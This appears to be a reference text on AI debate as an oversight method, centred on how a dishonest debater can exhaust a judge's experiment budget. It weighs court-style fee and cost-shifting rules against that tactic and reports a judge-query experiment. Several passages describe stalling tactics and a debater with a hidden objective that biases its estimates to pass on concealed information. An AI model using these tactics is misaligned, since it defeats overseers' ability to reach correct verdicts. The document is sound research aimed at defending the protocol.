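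*On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* gives Wald's approximation for the average total when the test stops. If Ann is right, the total ends at the upper limit 90% of the time and at the lower limit 10% of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758. Each weak test moves the total by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2007, in the right direction 55% of the time and in the wrong direction 45% of the time, for an average gain of 0.0201. Dividing 1.758 by 0.0201 gives an average of about 88 tests.

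The approximation ignores that the total moves in steps and usually overshoots the limit a little. An exact calculation is easy here, because reaching a limit means that one answer leads by 11 results, and it gives an average of 88.2 tests. At 45 units each, they would cost about 3,970 units, nearly forty times the judge's budget, to achieve what one 60-unit test does.

A judge who fixed the number of repeats in advance and followed the majority would need about 163 repeats, at a cost of more than 7,300 units. The difference agrees with a theoretical result from Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), who calculate in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that at 90% accuracy a sequential test needs 46% fewer observations on average than a fixed one. They prove that, when the two error rates are equal, the saving always lies between 36% and 75%. Their proof is for a continuous stream of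 noisy data, which resembles a long series of small tests.

The figure of 88 also assumes that each repeat gives the judge only a direction. If the judge could pool the citation counts from all the runs, a large difference would count for more than a small one. With normally distributed errors, about 56 sequential repeats would then be enough, but they would still use about 2,500 units.

Flexible stopping may also help Ann by letting the judge run a shortened decisive test. In the two-stage version of the test, after Bob had spent 45 units, the judge would still have enough budget for the 45-unit training and two-thirds of the look-ups. If all the errors came from checking too few citations, this shortened test would be right about 85% of the time. This option isn't available in the running example, which treats the decisive test as a single 60-unit package. Even if the test could be split,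 Bob could block it by spending 56 units, because the remaining 44 wouldn't cover the training.

### The value of a test to the judge

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before deciding. For the judge, we can measure it as the increase in the probability of a right verdict. An undecided judge who has to guess is right half the time, so a test with accuracy p is worth p − ½. The decisive test is worth 40 percentage points and the weak one 5.

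The table applies this to Bob's requests, using this reference's own calculations. They assume that the nine small tests are independent, that the judge follows the result (or the majority, when there are several), and that a judge who learns nothing declares a draw.

| Request | Cost | Probability that the better-supported answer is true | Gain per unit, in percentage points | Bob's expected reward |
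|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | 60 | 90% | 0.67 | −0.80 |
| Audit of reference formatting | 45 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nine small tests, each right 55% of the time | 45 | 62% | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| Nine small tests, each right 70% of the time | 45 | 90% | 0.89 | −0.80 |
| One weak test | 45 | 55% | 0.11 | −0.10 |

If the default is a draw, the audit is Bob's best choice, but the weak test is nearly as good for him and easier to defend. He would lose slightly more often than he wins, instead of losing nine times in ten.

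A test has value in this sense only if it could change the verdict. Suppose Bob has persuaded the judge that his answer is 70% likely to be right. A weak result in Ann's favour would raise the probability of her answer only from 30% to 34%. The judge would still side with Bob, so the weak test is worthless. The decisive test could still change the judge's mind, but it now seems worth only 20 points, because the judge expects to be right 70% of the time without it. If Bob gets the judge to 90%, even the decisive test seems worthless. The judge therefore values a test least when they are confidently wrong.

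Measuring information in bits avoids part of this problem, because it counts any reduction in the judge's uncertainty, even if the verdict stays the same. For an undecided judge, the decisive test provides 0.53 bits, more than 70 times the weak test's 0.007. For a judge who is 90% sure of Bob's answer, the decisive test still provides 0.21 bits. A judge who suspects that persuasion has already moved them too far would do better to rank tests by bits.

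### An experiment with a few factual checks

These calculations assume that the judge interprets every result correctly. A 2026 experiment suggests that real judges may misinterpret some results, and that running a few checks can sometimes be worse than running none.

A collaborator of Jack Maiorino, a machine-learning practitioner, ran the first version. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote page-long descriptions of three invented continents and their political systems, histories and unresolved problems. The collaborator then generated 106 questions, each requiring several facts from a description. One question was whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to its rival's.

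Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds. One defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and both could read the full description. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the debate, but could put a limited number of factual queries to an "oracle", another copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, each judge decided 318 debates at every query budget except 20, which only the larger judge tried, in 39 debates.

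| Queries allowed | Dishonest win rate, 70B judge | Dishonest win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worst with two queries. The perfect score with 20 queries is weak evidence that more queries solve the problem, because even if the true rate of dishonest wins had stayed at 5.3%, 39 independent debates would have produced none about one time in eight.

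The collaborator read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and incorrectly with them, and found two main failures. In the first, the honest debater made a true or nearly true statement, the judge asked about it, and the oracle wrongly contradicted it. For example, a judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the oracle answered no. This failure accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a yes, and concluded that this debater had the better case. This failure accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

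These percentages are now doubtful. Maiorino's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, a series of progress updates on the follow-up, reports that an audit of the code found two bugs: the software had recorded every "not addressed" as "no" and had garbled almost every query on its way to the oracle. The team withdrew its conclusions about why the judges failed. In the original data, a small number of queries had raised the dishonest win rate by 7.2 points. When the team fixed the bugs and judged the same debates again, the increase was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.9). The improvement with more queries did not reappear.

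Extra turns that gave the judge no information still raised the error by 1.6 points, so part of the harm did not come from the facts. When the team showed a fresh copy of the judge the same queries and answers in a neutral table, much of the harm disappeared. Maiorino suggests that the conversational format, or the judge's commitment to its earlier questions, may be part of the cause.

The team then generated new debates, because each debater in the first set had known the opponent's case in advance. Two queries raised the judges' error by 3.9 points. It later emerged that the software had also failed to swap the positions of the right and wrong answers as planned, and a reanalysis that adjusted for this put the increase at 4.6 points. In a third round with the same debates and two judges, a single query raised the error by 3.8 points, with most of the increase coming from one judge.

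The effect was much smaller with stronger judges. The last round had 1,070 questions and seven judges, most of them recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They were wrong 4.34% of the time with no queries, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. The increase of 0.77 percentage points with one query passed the team's preregistered statistical test. However, about one in ten of the queries that reached the oracle broke, or may have broken, the rule against asking for the answer. If those queries changed the verdict in as few as 0.25% of sessions, the effect could disappear. Maiorino calls it "suggestive, not settled". The team had also changed the debaters after an early trial met its stopping rule because the judges made too few mistakes for any effect to show.

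The project shows that scarce checks do harm, at least for weaker judges, but it does not show a debater deliberately exhausting the budget. The judge chose the queries, and the debaters only argued for their answers. Every query used the same amount of the budget, and the dishonest debater could not use up the judge's allowance. If debaters could propose the checks, the dishonest one could pick claims that are true but irrelevant to waste the budget. How often that would work is unknown.

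The language models in the experiment had to choose their own queries and interpret the answers, and they seem to have gone wrong at these steps. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory of judge queries, the number of bits that a judge must inspect grows only logarithmically, but the judge follows a procedure that picks the right bits and draws the right conclusion from them. The results therefore do not necessarily conflict with the theory.

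### Ranking requests before paying for them

The judge's most direct defence is to screen requests. Before approving a test, the judge estimates its accuracy, calculates the expected information per unit of cost, and compares the result with those of the other available tests. If the estimates are correct, this works well against Bob. The audit scores zero, the weak test scores far below the decisive one, and the nine small tests are chosen only if they score highest.

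Ranking tests one at a time can still waste the budget. Suppose Bob finds a 45-unit test that is right 82% of the time. It gains 32 points, or 0.71 per unit, so it ranks above the decisive test, which gains 0.67 per unit. But if the judge runs Bob's test first, the remaining 55 units are too few for the decisive test, and the verdict is right 82% of the time instead of 90%. The judge should instead compare complete plans that fit within the 100 units. A plan can include a preparatory test that is useless alone, as long as enough of the budget remains for the test it prepares for.

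Before the test, the judge should also write down what each possible result would mean. For the decisive test, the judge might write that a result in Ann's favour multiplies the odds on her answer by 9 and a result in Bob's favour divides them by 9. An irrelevant test is then easy to spot, because the judge would have to write the same thing next to every result. Each debater could record a prediction at the same time.

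A written rule also protects the judge after the result arrives. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation of it that a debater chose strategically. Bob's audit might correctly show that the method makes references tidier, and he could present this as a sign that the model has become more careful with its sources. Bob can do this less easily if the judge has already recorded that tidier references favour neither answer. Maiorino's finding about the neutral table suggests also showing the judge all the results together, separately from the argument about them.

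### When the judge cannot estimate a test's value

All of this depends on estimates that the judge may not be able to make. To know that the weak test is right only 55% of the time, the judge must know how much training runs vary, how often the model invents citations and how many of them the catalogue would miss. Debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, so the judge may have to ask Ann and Bob for these estimates.

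The debaters will disagree about how reliable the tests are. Suppose Ann correctly says that the decisive test is right 90% of the time and the nine small tests together are right 62% of the time. Bob says 60% for the decisive test, because it trains each copy only once and one unlucky run could spoil it, and 95% for the small tests, because they repeat the training nine times. His argument is plausible. A judge who averages the two debaters' estimates gets 75% for the decisive test and 78.5% for the small ones, and so chooses the small ones, which are also cheaper. Bob's expected reward rises from −0.80 to −0.24. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, so training would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

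Writing down what a result means doesn't help if the judge gets the meaning wrong. If the judge accepts Bob's figure of 95%, the small tests will leave them 95% sure of the false answer in 38% of debates, which is worse than leaving them undecided.

If the judge insists on a test that both debaters accept, Bob has no reason to accept a good one, because in a zero-sum game any test that improves Ann's expected reward makes his worse. The judge could instead let the debaters argue about each test's accuracy as a separate question. That takes up the judge's attention, which is also part of the budget, and may lead to another factual dispute that only an experiment can settle. For example, finding out how much training runs vary requires several training runs.

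The difficulty probably grows with the gap in skill between judge and debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate at the same skill gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. The study did not involve choosing experiments, so it is only indirect evidence.

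Past results could replace some of the debaters' estimates. A judge who has records of similar tests on questions with known answers can count how often each type of test was right. This would suit a laboratory that runs the same kind of experiment hundreds of times, but there would be few records for a new training method.

The judge can compare some tests without any estimates. If two tests use the same amount of the budget and one's results are a scrambled version of the other's, nobody with a decision to make should prefer the scrambled version, whatever they believe beforehand. This follows from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. The weak test is as informative as the decisive test would be if somebody reversed its result at random 44% of the time, though the judge doesn't need to know that figure. Checking 20 of the citations can't be more informative than checking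 all 200, so a judge whose budget covers the full test can reject a cut-down copy that would leave too little for it. The theorem doesn't help with the audit or the nine small models, because neither is a cut-down copy of the decisive test.

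## Fees and rules on who pays for a test

A judge who can't estimate a test's value could charge a fee for it instead. Ann and Bob know more than the judge about what each test is likely to show, and a debater who has to pay for a test will request it only if it is worth the fee. *How We Got Here* (Elliott, 2018) makes this argument about American courts, where the side asking for evidence generally knows better than the judge how much it needs that evidence. In debate, though, a useless test can be worth a lot to the debater who requests it. Bob gains 0.8 if the useless test blocks the decisive one, so a small fee won't stop him.

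### Cost-shifting in debates and in court

Cost-shifting means making the judge or the opponent bear the cost of a test or refutation that one's own move made necessary. Bob shifts a cost to the judge when he requests his audit, because the 41 units come out of the fund rather than from him. He can also shift costs to Ann without requesting any tests. Suppose he writes a few sentences raising five objections to the decisive test, each of which takes 8 units to check, and the judge won't rely on the test until somebody has checked them all. Ann now has to request 40 units of checks as well as the 60-unit test. The budget just covers everything, but if debaters pay for what they request, Bob's objections have increased Ann's bill by two-thirds.

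Litigants have a similar opportunity. Before a US civil trial, each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions, a process called discovery. In 1978, the Supreme Court stated a presumption that the side answering a request pays for the work, and Elliott reports that judges almost always apply it. John Setear, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in 1989 that a request can therefore give the requester an "informational" benefit from what the answer reveals and an "impositional" benefit from what it costs the other side.

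Impositional requests work because most cases end in a settlement, and a defendant will pay to avoid an expensive process. Cooter and Rubinfeld, in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (1994), assume that the two sides split the savings from settling equally. So each extra dollar the plaintiff can credibly threaten to make the defendant spend raises the settlement by 50 cents. A request that costs $1,000 to make and $10,000 to answer would raise it by $4,500, half the difference between the two costs, even if the documents were worthless.

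Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, responded to Setear in *Discovery as Abuse* (1989). He argued that judges can't reliably detect impositional requests, because they look like legitimate ones and only the requester knows the difference. He therefore thought that threatening to punish abusers achieves little. In a passage Elliott quotes, he concludes that only "an automatic reversal of costs is likely to do the trick."

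Lawyers usually use "cost-shifting" for this remedy, in which a court makes the requester pay, and not for the abuse. Elliott dislikes the term because it implies that a cost naturally belongs to one side. He follows the economist Ronald Coase, who observed that the crops and the cattle together create the cost of a fence between a farm and a ranch. Similarly, the decisive test is necessary because Bob says the method works and Ann denies it. The designer has to decide who pays by considering how the debaters would act under each rule.

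### How an AI debater pays

During training, a debater receives a reward after each debate, and the designer can subtract a fee from that reward for each test the debater requests. Let r be the fee for each unit of the experiment budget that a test uses. At r = 0.01, the 60-unit test reduces the requester's reward by 0.6, which is a lot when a win is worth 1. The fee can only change which tests the debaters request. It doesn't replenish the experiment budget, because the judge's side still has to supply the computing time and the people.

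The game stays zero-sum only if the deduction passes to the opponent. If the deduction vanishes instead, both debaters may gain by avoiding tests. Legal reformers face the same choice. Under a proposal by Cameron Norris that Elliott describes, a party that loses at an early stage would pay for the discovery it demanded, but the money would go to the government rather than to the other party.

One advantage of a fee per unit over a fee per request is that Bob gains nothing by splitting a large request into small ones, since nine 5-unit tests cost him as much as one 45-unit test. But he pays the same rate whether a test is informative or useless.

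### Three fees for Ann and Bob

A fee works only if it makes stalling worse for Bob than facing the decisive test and still leaves Ann better off with the test than with a draw. The calculations below assume that the judge grants every request and declares a draw if the budget runs out.

Suppose first that neither debater receives the fee. If Bob stalls with his 41-unit audit, he gets a draw and pays 41r, so his payoff is −41r. If he doesn't stall, Ann requests the decisive test and Bob expects −0.8. The fee therefore deters him only at a rate above about 0.02. Ann expects 0.8 − 60r from the decisive test, which is better than a draw only if the rate is below 0.0133. No rate deters Bob while keeping the test worthwhile for Ann. At 0.02, Bob has no reason to stall, but only because Ann would no longer request the test.

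This fee fails because Bob pays less to stall than Ann pays to test. To block a test that uses c units of a budget of B, Bob must spend slightly more than B − c. He pays more than Ann only if her test uses less than half the budget. If the decisive test used 40 units, Bob would have to spend 61, and any fee rate between 0.0131 and 0.02 would work. A more accurate test increases Ann's gain from running it and Bob's gain from blocking it equally, so accuracy doesn't affect whether a suitable rate exists.

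The judge can also make a vanishing fee work by charging for requests that it refuses. Suppose the judge always approves the decisive test but approves Bob's audit only one time in four. Bob gains 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on average from each attempt and pays 41r, so a rate above 0.0049 deters him. Ann will still request her test at any rate below 0.0133. A rate that deters Bob but not Ann exists as long as the judge approves fewer than 68% of Bob's stalls. Screening therefore helps even when it is unreliable, provided that the judge rarely rejects an honest request.

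If the fee goes to the opponent instead, Bob has another reason not to stall, because he would lose the 60r that Ann would have paid him for the decisive test. He gets −41r if he stalls and −0.8 + 60r if he faces the test, so he prefers the test when r is above about 0.008. Ann's limit is still 0.0133, because she pays the same fee whoever receives it. Rates between 0.008 and 0.0133 therefore work.

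At a rate of 0.01, for example, Bob expects −0.2 from the test and −0.41 from stalling. The same rate would work for any 60-unit test that is right more than 80% of the time. With a less accurate test, Ann would rather accept a draw. That may be a loss for the judge, because a test that is right 75% of the time is still useful when nothing better is available.

The third option is a fee that the designer refunds if the requester wins and that otherwise goes to no one. Bob's stall ends in a draw, so he gets no refund, and deterring him still takes a rate above 0.02. But Ann wins nine times in ten and pays only when she loses, so her expected fee is 0.1 × 60r, or 6r. She prefers the test as long as 0.8 − 6r is above zero, which raises her limit to about 0.133, ten times what it was before.

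A designer could also combine the refund with the transfer, so that a requester who doesn't win pays the fee to the opponent. Bob then compares −41r with −0.8 + 6r, and the fee deters him at any rate above 0.017. The game stays zero-sum, and the range is as wide as with the refund alone. The figures in the table are this reference's own calculations.

| What happens to the fee | Rate needed to deter Bob | Rate at which Ann stops requesting the test | Rates that work |
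|---|---|---|---|
| It vanishes | 0.02 | 0.0133 | None |
| It passes to the opponent | 0.008 | 0.0133 | 0.008 to 0.0133 |
| It vanishes, but a winner gets it back | 0.02 | 0.133 | 0.02 to 0.133 |
| It passes to the opponent, but a winner gets it back | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.017 to 0.133 |

### How wrong verdicts weaken the refund

A refund depends on the verdict, so it works less well when verdicts are often wrong. If the judge misreads one test result in ten, the decisive test leads to the right verdict 82% of the time instead of 90%. Ann then loses and pays more often, and her limit falls from 0.133 to 0.059.

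Bob can also recover his fee if the verdict is wrong. Instead of the audit, he could request the 45-unit weak test, which points to the true answer 55% of the time. He then wins 45% of debates and pays the fee only when he loses, so his expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.55 × 45r. The rate needed to deter him rises from 0.02 to 0.028. An uninformative audit is a poor choice for Bob under this rule because it can't get him a refund.

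A best-guess default makes the problem worse, because Bob can win without any useful evidence. If the judge is undecided and guesses after the audit, Bob wins half the time, and the rate must reach 0.039 to deter him. If he has misled the judge enough that the guess is right only 30% of the time, he expects 0.4 − 0.3 × 41r from stalling, and the rate must reach 0.098. Ann's limit also rises, to 0.2, because she now expects to lose without the test. No rate works once the judge's guess is right less than about 15% of the time.

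The designer must set the rate without knowing how well the judge will guess. A rate of 0.1 works when the judge guesses right 30% or 50% of the time. But if the judge guesses right 84% of the time, Ann expects 0.68 from the guess and only 0.2 from the test, so she doesn't request the test. Only rates between about 0.0035 and 0.02 would work for a judge that accurate.

### Requester pays

Under the rules described so far, the requester pays, at least until a refund. Cooter and Rubinfeld give the best case for this. They call a discovery request a misuse if it costs the two sides more in total than it adds to the value of the requester's claim. Suppose a request adds $3,000 to a plaintiff's claim and costs her $500 to make, but costs the defendant $5,000 to answer. She makes the request if each side pays its own costs, but not if she has to pay the whole $5,500. When the requester pays, the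 court doesn't have to estimate what the information is worth to her, and only checks that the defendant's bill is reasonable.

In debate, this argument has a gap. The requester-pays rule ensures that a request is worth its price to the requester, but Bob's audit meets that condition, since at a rate of 0.01 it costs him 0.41 and gains him 0.8. The audit isn't a misuse by Cooter and Rubinfeld's definition. They note that much of a request's private value comes from taking something from the other side and has little value to society. In a zero-sum debate, everything Bob gains from the audit comes from Ann.

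Bob's five objections to the decisive test would also work under this rule. If the fee passes to the opponent at a rate of 0.01, Ann would pay 0.4 for the checks and 0.6 for the test. Her expected reward would fall to −0.2, so she would accept a draw. Bob would pay nothing for the objections and would receive Ann's fees if she went ahead.

Bob could also demand improvements to Ann's test. Cooter and Rubinfeld warn that when the requester pays, the responding side may discourage requests by inflating the cost of answering, for example by hiring a more expensive lawyer. Elliott thinks this is a smaller danger than overbroad requests, because judges already review inflated bills when they award legal fees. In debate, a trusted system runs the test, so Bob can't inflate the bill directly, but he can insist on more questions or a second library catalogue. At a rate of 0.01, Ann gives up once the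 test costs more than 80 units. The judge could charge Bob for the additions he demands, though some of them may be good scientific practice.

Charging the requester may also be unfair. Martin Redish and Colleen McNamara argued in 2011 that requesters should pay because they benefit from the evidence. Elliott replies that a requester may need the evidence to right a wrong the other side committed, and that charging her for it "adds insult to injury." He prefers rules that allocate the cost afterwards, when a court can more easily see whether the claim was valid. In debate, a refund to the winner allocates the cost afterwards in the same way.

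### Loser pays

Under a loser-pays rule, the losing debater pays for all the tests, including the opponent's. Courts in much of the world follow a similar rule. Elliott cites a survey of 35 legal systems, almost all of which make the loser pay at least a large part of the winner's legal expenses.

The rule protects an honest debater who needs a test that uses a lot of the budget. Ann pays the fee only in the one case in ten where the test misleads the judge, so her expected payoff is 0.8 − 6r, the same as with a refund. The rule also raises the expected fee for defending a false answer. Bob's expected payoff is −0.8 − 54r if the decisive test goes ahead. If he could concede for −1 and no fee, he would do so whenever r was above 0.0037, and the judge would keep the 60 units.

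But Bob does better by stalling than by conceding. If the default is a draw, nobody loses and nobody pays, so stalling also lets him avoid the 54r. This raises his gain from stalling from 0.8 to 0.8 + 54r. Charging him for his own audit after a draw wouldn't solve this, since the 41r he would pay is less than the 54r he avoids. The refund has a different effect because it never makes Bob pay for Ann's test.

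The probable winner can abuse a loser-pays rule too. Suppose the loser's payment goes to the winner. After requesting the decisive test, but before seeing the result, Ann could spend the remaining 40 units on any tests, even though the judge would learn nothing from them. She expects to collect 40r nine times in ten and pay it once in ten, for an average profit of 32r.

Florida tried loser pays in medical malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. The economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder compared insurers' records of claims under this rule with claims under the usual American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers. Plaintiffs dropped more claims under loser pays. Those who continued won more often at trial, and both jury awards and settlements were larger on average. This suggests that the rule filtered out weak claims, although defendants also spent more on the cases that went to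 trial.

A plaintiff who drops a weak claim resembles a debater who decides not to defend a false answer. A loser-pays rule might therefore help in the original form of debate, where debaters choose their own answers. When the researcher assigns the sides, Bob can't drop his answer, so the main benefit Hughes and Snyder found would disappear.

### Equal shares

Splitting every fee equally is most attractive when both debaters want the same test, perhaps because neither knows how it will turn out. The split halves Ann's fee for the decisive test, so she would request it at any vanishing fee below 0.0267. If the debaters paid their halves to each other, the payments would cancel, leaving no fee.

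Cooter and Rubinfeld favour equal burdens for a different reason. If discovery costs one side much more than the other, the side paying more will accept a worse settlement than the merits of its case justify. They show that when the sides bear equal costs, have equal bargaining strength and correctly expect an unbiased trial, the settlement matches what a fully informed court would award.

However, when the debaters split fees equally, Ann pays half the fee for the audit Bob uses to stall. Bob pays 20.5r for his half of the audit and avoids paying 30r for his half of the decisive test, so the fee gives him slightly more reason to stall than he would have without it.

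Cooter and Rubinfeld avoid a similar problem with a two-part rule: the responding side pays up to a fixed limit, and the requester pays anything beyond it. In their example, the plaintiff's requests cost the defendant $2,000 to answer, and the defendant's requests cost the plaintiff $1,000. With the limit at $1,500, the plaintiff reimburses the defendant $500, so each side pays $1,500. The plaintiff also pays the full cost of any further requests it makes. The limit must not depend on what the parties spend, or they would try to influence it, so Cooter and Rubinfeld suggest using averages from similar past cases.

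In debate, the equivalent is a free allowance, with a fee on anything above it. If each debater can request 20 units for free, Bob is charged for 21 units of his audit and Ann for 40 units of her test. If the fees go to the opponent, rates between 0.0131 and 0.02 work. The allowance makes small, useful tests free, which removes one drawback of a fee. But it has to stay well below 41 units, because at that level Bob could block the decisive test without a fee.

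### The side whose claim made the test necessary

This rule targets cost-shifting directly. If Bob objects that the library catalogue misses real publications, he pays for the check, even if Ann requests it. Bob, rather than Ann, would pay the 40r for his five objections. He would then have to choose the objections that matter most, and Ann could answer all of those without giving up the decisive test.

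The judge has to decide which claim made a test necessary, and Coase's argument suggests there may be no correct answer. If the rule charges whoever makes a claim, a debater can deny everything and leave the opponent to pay for the proof. If it charges whoever denies a claim, a debater can make as many claims as possible and leave the opponent to pay for disputing them. Rewording the question could also change who pays, just as it can change who bears a burden of proof.

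The rule can also encourage stalling. In the running example, Bob would pay 60r for the decisive test because he claims that the method works. He would also pay for the audit, which follows from one of his claims, but only 41r. The table compares the four rules at a rate of 0.01, with a fee that vanishes and a draw as the default. Without a fee, Bob gains 0.8 from stalling. These figures are again this reference's own calculations.

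| Who pays | Bob's fee if he stalls | Bob's expected fee if the decisive test goes ahead | Bob's gain from stalling | Ann's expected reward from the decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | 0.41 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Loser | 0 | 0.54 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| Both equally | 0.205 | 0.30 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Side whose claim made the test necessary (Bob) | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Of the four rules, only "requester pays" makes stalling less attractive than it would be with no fee, because it is the only one under which Bob pays more for his own audit than for Ann's test. The other three are better for Ann. A designer could use "requester pays" with a refund for the main tests and make the objector pay for checks on somebody else's test.

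### What courts do instead of charging a fixed fee

American federal courts mostly rely on the judge's discretion. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case." *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the text behind the 2015 version, lists six considerations: the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, the importance of the discovery to the outcome, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. The amendments also let a judge specify how the parties share the expense. According to *Getting to Proportional* (2014), courts had often assumed this power already.

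According to the official note to the amendments, the responding party usually knows best what an answer will cost, and the requesting party should be able to explain why the information matters. A debate judge could similarly ask one debater what a test will cost and the other why it matters, although Ann and Bob may both misstate what they know.

The history of Rule 26 gives little reason for confidence in this kind of screening. The rule makers first adopted most of the proportionality factors in 1983 to reduce excessive discovery. By 2000, according to the same note, people had repeatedly told the committee that courts weren't using the limits as intended, so it added a reminder. In 2015, it moved the factors back into the definition of what a party may request. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve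 Proportionality* (2015) reports that the committee received more than 2,000 public comments, including objections that the factors were ambiguous. Elliott similarly complains that the older standard of "undue" expense doesn't specify how much expense is due.

A judge in New York set out a more specific test in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case about old emails on backup tapes. Her seven factors, of which the first two counted most, were how closely the request targeted relevant information, whether that information was available elsewhere, how the cost compared with the amount in dispute, how it compared with each side's resources, each side's ability and incentive to control the cost, how important the issues were, and how much each side would benefit from the information.

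Before deciding who should pay, the judge had UBS restore a sample of five tapes at its own expense. She then ordered Zubulake, the former employee suing the bank, to pay a quarter of the cost of restoring the rest. Ann and Bob's judge could similarly start with a small pilot that shows how much results vary between training runs. The pilot would have to use no more than 40 units, or it would leave too little budget for the decisive test.

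### How common is the problem in court?

Some of the evidence that litigants use discovery to impose costs comes from people with an interest in limiting discovery. Elliott cites a survey of large companies' litigation costs by Lawyers for Civil Justice and other groups. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies produced an average of about 5 million pages, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits. He also recalls a General Electric executive saying that avoiding discovery costs drove 90% of the company's settlement decisions. Producing the unused pages wasn't necessarily wasteful, since nobody can know which pages matter before reading them.

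In *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, Lahav (2018) replies that Easterbrook offered no empirical basis for his claim that judges exercise little control over discovery. The Supreme Court still relied on that claim in 2007 when it made lawsuits harder to start. Lahav points out that defendants can also raise costs, for example by demanding a psychological evaluation of the plaintiff. Surveys suggest that discovery costs are usually small and proportionate to the stakes, so she thinks abuse is unlikely to be a problem in most cases. But she also considers the surveys unreliable, and proposes recording every discovery request in court files so that researchers can count them.

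Restricting requests can also block valuable tests, and this loss is hard to see. Lahav describes litigation over a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, in which one plaintiff's expert discovered why the switch was defective before the company did. At the start of the case, nobody could have shown that the expert's inspection would be worth its price. A fee would discourage this kind of request in debate too, especially if the honest debater doesn't know in advance what a test will find.

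### Where the comparison breaks down

Impositional discovery works by making the opponent pay to answer requests. Ann pays nothing for Bob's audit, but it helps him by using up the judge's budget, which she needs. Courts have no such budget. Each side mostly pays to search its own files, so one side's expensive request doesn't automatically prevent the other from making requests too. A rule that stops litigants from burdening each other may therefore do little to stop a debater from draining the judge's budget.

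Litigants can also settle, whereas debaters normally argue until the judge reaches a verdict. A vanishing fee could give debaters a reason to do something like settling. At a rate of 0.01, the decisive test leaves Ann with 0.2 and Bob with −0.8, a joint loss of 0.6. If rewards depend on the judge's confidence, Bob could instead concede just enough to leave the judge 75% sure of Ann's answer, which would give Ann 0.5 and Bob −0.5. Both would do better than with the test, but the judge would be less certain of the right answer. A fee that passes to the opponent creates no joint loss, so it doesn't give debaters this reason to settle.

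Some legal objections to fees are weaker in debate. Two copies of the same model have no difference in wealth, so debate avoids the problem critics worry about in court, where making people pay for discovery could keep the poor from suing. Debaters also have no lawyers who earn more by prolonging the case. But training involves many debates, so a model could discover a badly chosen fee rate and exploit it far more systematically than most litigants could.

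### Debaters that want something else

A fee affects a debater only if it cares about the reward that the fee reduces. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, considers debaters that also have a hidden objective. It writes a debater's total payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is the debater's success in the debate, Ψ is how well it achieves the hidden objective, and λ is how much it values the hidden objective relative to success in the debate.

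In the paper's main example, one debater's hidden objective is to pass on information unrelated to the verdict. This debater has to estimate a probability at every step. It can make each estimate slightly too high or too low, depending on a hidden fact, and still win about as often. Each step may carry very little information, but the total grows over a long debate. The paper concludes that rewarding or penalising the debater for the accuracy of its estimates is generally insufficient, because the debater may gain more from passing on the information than it loses through the penalty.

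The paper doesn't discuss fees for experiments, but the same reasoning applies to Bob. Suppose he wants to keep people from learning the true effect of the training method, and gains an extra L whenever the decisive test doesn't happen. With a fee of 0.01 that passes to the opponent, stalling gets him −0.41 + L and facing the test gets him −0.2, so he stalls if L is more than 0.21. The designer can raise this fee only to 0.0133 before Ann stops requesting the test, and Bob still stalls if L is more than about 0.55. With a vanishing fee of 0.1 and a refund, he stalls only if L is more than 3.3, but the designer can't observe L and so can't know whether this fee will stop him.

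"When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate" proposes letting the opponent claim that a debater's estimates over many rounds lean in one direction, instead of disputing a single estimate. The judge then checks their average. Under the paper's assumptions, a debater that reports its estimates without bias still wins at least 60% of the time when its answer is true, while one that biases every estimate by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time, but the judge has to do more checking. For test requests, a comparable rule would let Ann challenge all of Bob's requests together. But if the penalty were only another deduction from his reward, a large enough L would outweigh that too, so the judge would also need the power to refuse his remaining requests.

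## Stakes forfeited when a prediction fails

A fee takes the same amount from a debater whatever a test shows. A stake is reward that a debater bets on a predicted result and loses only if the prediction fails. Ann expects the decisive test to go her way nine times in ten, so she would seldom lose a stake on it. Bob can predict an irrelevant test's result just as well, but so can Ann, so they have no disagreement to bet on.

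### Registering predictions before a test

The AI agents in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration* register predictions before each experiment, and debaters could do the same. The debater who requests a test lists its possible results. For the decisive test, these might be that the method cuts the number of citations the model invents by at least half, or that it does not. Each debater writes down the result it expects. The judge then reveals both predictions, and either debater may change its own to match the other's.

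If the predictions agree, the judge records the predicted result without running the test and keeps the money. If they differ, the debaters put up their stakes and the trusted system runs the test. A debater whose prediction fails loses its stake, and the judge updates on the result as usual.

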